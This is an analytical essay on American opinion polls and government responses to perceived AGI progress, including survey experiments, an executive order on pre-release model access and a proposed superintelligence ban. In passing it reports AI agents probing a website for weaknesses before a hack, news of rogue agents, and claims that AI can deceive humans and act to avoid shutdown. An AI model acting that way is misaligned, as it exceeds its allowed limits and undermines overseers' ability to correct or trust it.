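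The expectation of harm did grow over the following months. In March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac repeated the question in September 2026 and got 53%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who say AI does more harm than good rose similarly, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

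The timing fits a perceived shift in late 2025, but news of the better agents does not seem to have reached many more people. According to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose by about seven points a year from 2022 to 2025, but only from 47% to 48% between 2025 and February 2026. Pew dropped a short introduction to the question in 2026, which may have affected the 2026 figure.

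Gallup's longer series also weakens the case that people fear AI more when they think it is more capable. In 2023, 40% thought AI did more harm than good, and the 2026 figure is a return to about that level. Yet people rated AI's abilities somewhat higher in 2026 than in 2023. The share who said AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving and by six for financial advice.

### What happens when people hear that AGI is near

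Polls taken at different dates cannot show whether expecting AI sooner causes people to want different policies. Menon and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* by randomly assigning 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted "transformative AI" would replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

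Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. People who read any of the three forecasts were more concerned about unemployment than people who read none, but their policy preferences did not change. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, when each forecast was considered separately, only the 2060 version significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable.

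The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. Suppose half of each group supported a policy. The margin of error for the difference between two groups is then:

1.96 × √(0.25/610 + 0.25/610) ≈ 0.056

That is 5.6 percentage points, so a real increase of three points could easily have gone undetected, but a surge in support large enough to change an election would probably have shown up.

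There are also reasons to expect a different result today. The survey took place in March 2024, when human-level AI within two years sounded far-fetched to most people. Participants read an expert's forecast, which is much weaker than seeing an agent do a week of their own work. Most of the policies were about helping workers, and someone who believed AGI was near might have no new opinion about retraining but still want the government to test AI models before release. Menon and Zhang's result is good evidence that a forecast date alone does little to change people's views, but it does not establish how people react to an apparent leap in ability.

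Focus groups in August 2026 suggest that incidents persuade people where forecasts do not. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, first showed participants a script citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Many treated the danger as conjecture. Then the extent of an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, became public. OpenAI's agents had probed the site for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that replacing the executives' warnings with an account of the incident had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that many participants were horrified.

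Most of them had not heard of the incident until the moderator described it, so it had not shaped the opinions they arrived with. The two rounds also involved different conversations, and Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random. Still, the contrast makes sense, because believing a forecast requires trusting whoever makes it, and the forecasters here were the heads of companies that sell AI. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought such warnings were marketing, although about half thought the leaders meant them.

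### Before and after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the closest thing to a natural experiment, because within weeks it changed how much people heard about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Democrats supported regulation more strongly than Republicans in both years, but by 2023 a majority of Republicans supported it too. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that people in Switzerland became less willing to accept AI after the boom in chatbots, while the share of news articles about AI rose sharply.

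Both results fit the idea that a perceived leap makes people want more control. But officials and citizens could also have reacted to stories about students cheating, copyright or false information, none of which requires AGI, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

Correlations have a similar problem. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who knew more about AI's current abilities were more likely to support strong regulation, according to Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran it. The firm measured this knowledge with 16 questions. In the highest-scoring group, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% in the lowest.

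The quiz results don't show that learning what AI can do makes people want to restrain it, because the scores partly reflect existing attitudes toward AI. The quiz included questions on whether AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down. The correct answer to both was yes, so people inclined to think AI dangerous would tend to get them right. People who used AI often or called themselves experts were more open to letting technology companies decide how to develop it.

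*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers seven countries and uses a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. Citizens generally preferred safety to innovation and public oversight to self-regulation by companies. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky and unpredictable. Randomizing the policy features shows which policies people like, but it cannot show that seeing AI as unpredictable caused the preference for safety, because the experiment did not randomly assign that belief.

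### Jobs, distrust and rogue agents

Fear for jobs is widespread and does not depend on AGI. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults and found that 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States. Gallup found that 79% expected this within the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway. Such trucks could replace him using narrow AI that can only drive.

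Job fears have also risen alongside the recent turn against AI. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share who said AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%, the largest increase of any age group. Newcomer's *US public opinion is shifting hard*, a review of polls, names fear for jobs and a lack of oversight as the main reasons for negative views.

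Menon and Zhang's experiment counts against this explanation, because the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment but no more supportive of any policy. Either the added concern was too small to matter, or worrying about jobs does not by itself lead people to demand rules. A newer experiment may help. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a plan to show 1,500 people one of three videos, on how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated topic, and then measure support for regulating AI.

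Distrust of the companies is just as common. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Using a 2023 survey of 1,099 adults, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of slowing or banning AI, and that those who saw greater risks were more supportive. But distrust has been fairly constant. In both 2024 and 2026, Pew found that 59% of Americans lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. Steady distrust can explain why demand for regulation is always high, but not why opinion turned more negative between 2025 and 2026.

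Party loyalty affects these answers too. The White House changed hands between 2024 and 2026, and over that period the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Both groups live with the same AI systems, so much of that gap probably reflects what they think of the people in charge.

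The public already wanted control over AI before the 2026 incidents with AI agents. In June, before the extent of the Hugging Face incident was known, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute campaigns on AI safety and asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to increase agreement. Even so, support had little room to grow.

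In Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after weeks of news about rogue agents, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life had not risen since March. The incidents may have changed what people feared, or given them a clearer example of it, without making many more people afraid.

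Distrust and fear for jobs therefore explain the public's demands better than a belief that AGI is near. However, only one experiment, in 2024, directly tested whether that belief is a cause, so the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence for distrust and fear for jobs.

### An argument from disappointment

Politicians also react to how close AGI seems. When GPT-5 disappointed users in August 2025, officials in the Trump administration cited its reception as evidence that AGI was not near. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". According to those narratives, he argued, one company's model would improve itself and leave all the others behind, but the leading models were getting similar scores. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively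 proven wrong".

Sacks had a point about the scores, because rivals should have fallen behind if one model had begun to improve itself rapidly. But this is evidence against only one route to AGI, which several companies could also approach side by side. Krishnan's conclusion went further and had less support. GPT-5 was on trend by METR's measurements, and users were disappointed because they had wrongly expected more.

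The argument in this case relied on a perception, and measurements of ability would have supported the opposite conclusion. GPT-5's reception gave officials a new reason for their position but probably did little to change policy. Two weeks before the model came out, the administration had already published an action plan that promised to remove rules that might hold AI companies back.

Their more lasting reason is competition with China. President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and Sacks have all argued that regulation could make the United States lose its technological lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump again objected that China would gain an advantage. That argument is stronger if AGI is close, because the benefit of building it first would be larger.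 Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would see the same news as a reason to regulate or slow down.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to analyze when a state does best by joining a moratorium. Joining is the best choice if losing control of AI would do enough harm relative to the other things at stake, but a state acts on the harm it perceives, which may differ from the true harm. A sudden belief that AGI is near would therefore push a government toward restraint only if it raised the perceived danger more than the perceived value of winning. The paper argues that the perceived danger is rising but concedes that public concern does not necessarily change policy.

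American voters seem to weigh AI rules against the country's lead in AI differently from their president. In February 2026, Change Research surveyed 1,741 registered voters and found that they preferred rules even if the country might lose its lead. They do not yet have the law most of them want. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of respondents said neither party would do a good job on AI.

### Early access and a forced withdrawal

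Ten months after its officials declared that the idea of imminent AGI had been disproved, the Trump administration began to intervene in the release of individual models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release. By its own terms, the order creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

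None of these measures needed a definition of AGI. There is always a most capable model, so a rule about "top" models applies at any level of ability. Export controls cover technology the government considers sensitive, which could include a narrow system good only at breaking into computers.

Judging by the timing, the most likely cause was an ability that particular models had shown in tests or demonstrations. In April, Anthropic had previewed Mythos, the model whose results on METR's tasks came closest to a real jump, and Newcomer wrote that month that Mythos could spur governments to regulate AI. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about how it tests models under the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials relied on test results, a demonstration or just a strong impression.

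Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the withdrawal was wise. Given what the public knows, Anthropic's models may have had a dangerous ability that the company fixed in 19 days, which would make the withdrawal a success. Officials may instead have overestimated the models and cut off paying customers for nearly three weeks for no reason.

### A ban that starts before the threshold

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies much more openly on a threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits listed in the bill.

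If the law banned only superintelligence, a regulator who waited for proof that a system was superintelligent might be too late to control it. The list is meant to solve this problem by covering traits that appear earlier and are easier to recognise. But each trait then becomes a threshold of its own, which current systems may already meet. For example, the ability to write and run software without supervision might well be a step toward superintelligence, but coding agents already have it. The libertarian magazine Reason made this objection in an article headlined *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Listing only traits that current systems lack would avoid the objection but would give less warning.

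The bill was mainly a response to a perceived threshold, since it is meant to prevent a kind of AI that nobody has yet shown to exist. The precursor traits are an attempt to turn that perception into testable abilities. The agent incidents and the executives' calls for a slowdown probably contributed too, but everything happened within a few weeks of Astra's release, so the timing doesn't show how much each mattered. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban.

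In November, Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would apply to an activity, so nobody would have to decide how intelligent a system was. But AI already helps human researchers build better AI, so lawmakers would still have to decide how much AI could contribute before the ban applied.

### When AGI is a term in a contract

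To have legal force, a threshold needs a definition, someone to decide whether a system has met it, and a consequence. In the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI's Charter defined artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's board would decide whether a system had reached it. If one had, Microsoft would lose its rights to technology developed afterwards.

Under the arrangement, OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft could gain by denying it for as long as possible. The Charter's wording was also too vague for a court to apply easily. The profit test that journalists reported would be much easier to check, but a company could pass it with a very popular chatbot that was far from AGI.

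In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made the declaration less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods if that had not already ended in 2030.

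An independent panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its experts could still disagree about what counts as AGI. Whoever chose the members would therefore have a large influence on the verdict.

In April 2026, the two companies abandoned their attempt to make AGI a legal trigger, even though they had expert lawyers and a great deal of money at stake. OpenAI's payments now run for a fixed period regardless of what its technology achieves. Less than five months later, Greg Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the original contract, a formal declaration by the board that it had done so could have started a dispute over billions of dollars. By September, such a declaration would no longer have affected the deal.

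### Acting early or waiting for measurement

Governments often have to decide before anyone has measured a new model properly. Let q be the chance that an alarming first impression is correct, L the loss if it is correct and the government waits, and K the cost of acting if it is false. Acting has the lower expected cost if:

q × L > (1 − q) × K

This is the same as q > K / (K + L). If waiting wrongly would do nine times as much damage as acting wrongly, the government should act whenever the impression has more than a 10% chance of being right. If the two mistakes would do equal damage, it should act only if the chance is above 50%.

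The case for acting early is that L may be very large and measurement is slow. By the summer of 2026, METR's tasks could no longer give a usable figure for the best models, so a government that insisted on a reliable one would still have been waiting when the next model came out. Early action can also do little harm if it is easy to reverse, as when Anthropic's customers got their models back after 19 days.

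Mistaken early action wastes time and deprives people of useful tools, and if officials raise a false alarm, people may ignore their next warning. Officials may also act at the wrong time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 60% of the public supported it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Such a pause would have ended that autumn, more than two years before agents became dependable. It would have been worthwhile only if governments had used the six months to prepare.

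The case for waiting for measurements is that first impressions of AI have been wrong in both directions. The reaction to GPT-5 would have led people to relax a few months before coding agents became dependable, while METR soon lowered its first estimate for Opus 4.6. Measurement lets officials correct such errors and explain their decisions to a court or a rival party. If waiting is a mistake, however, the damage may be irreversible, because a government can lift an unnecessary restriction but cannot recall a model that has already copied itself or been downloaded by thousands of people.

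In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that the evidence is too weak to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of waiting for certainty. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most new forecasts should not change what anyone does. She thinks a policy that depends on every small update is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

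Elmore wants an indefinite pause, and her argument works better for choosing a policy than for justifying its drawbacks. A five-year pause is much easier to justify if AGI would otherwise arrive in three years than if it would arrive in thirty. The case for the independent safety standards that 86% of Americans support depends less on when AGI arrives, because testers could apply them to each new model whether or not anyone called it AGI. But the standards would need tests that are still difficult for the best models.
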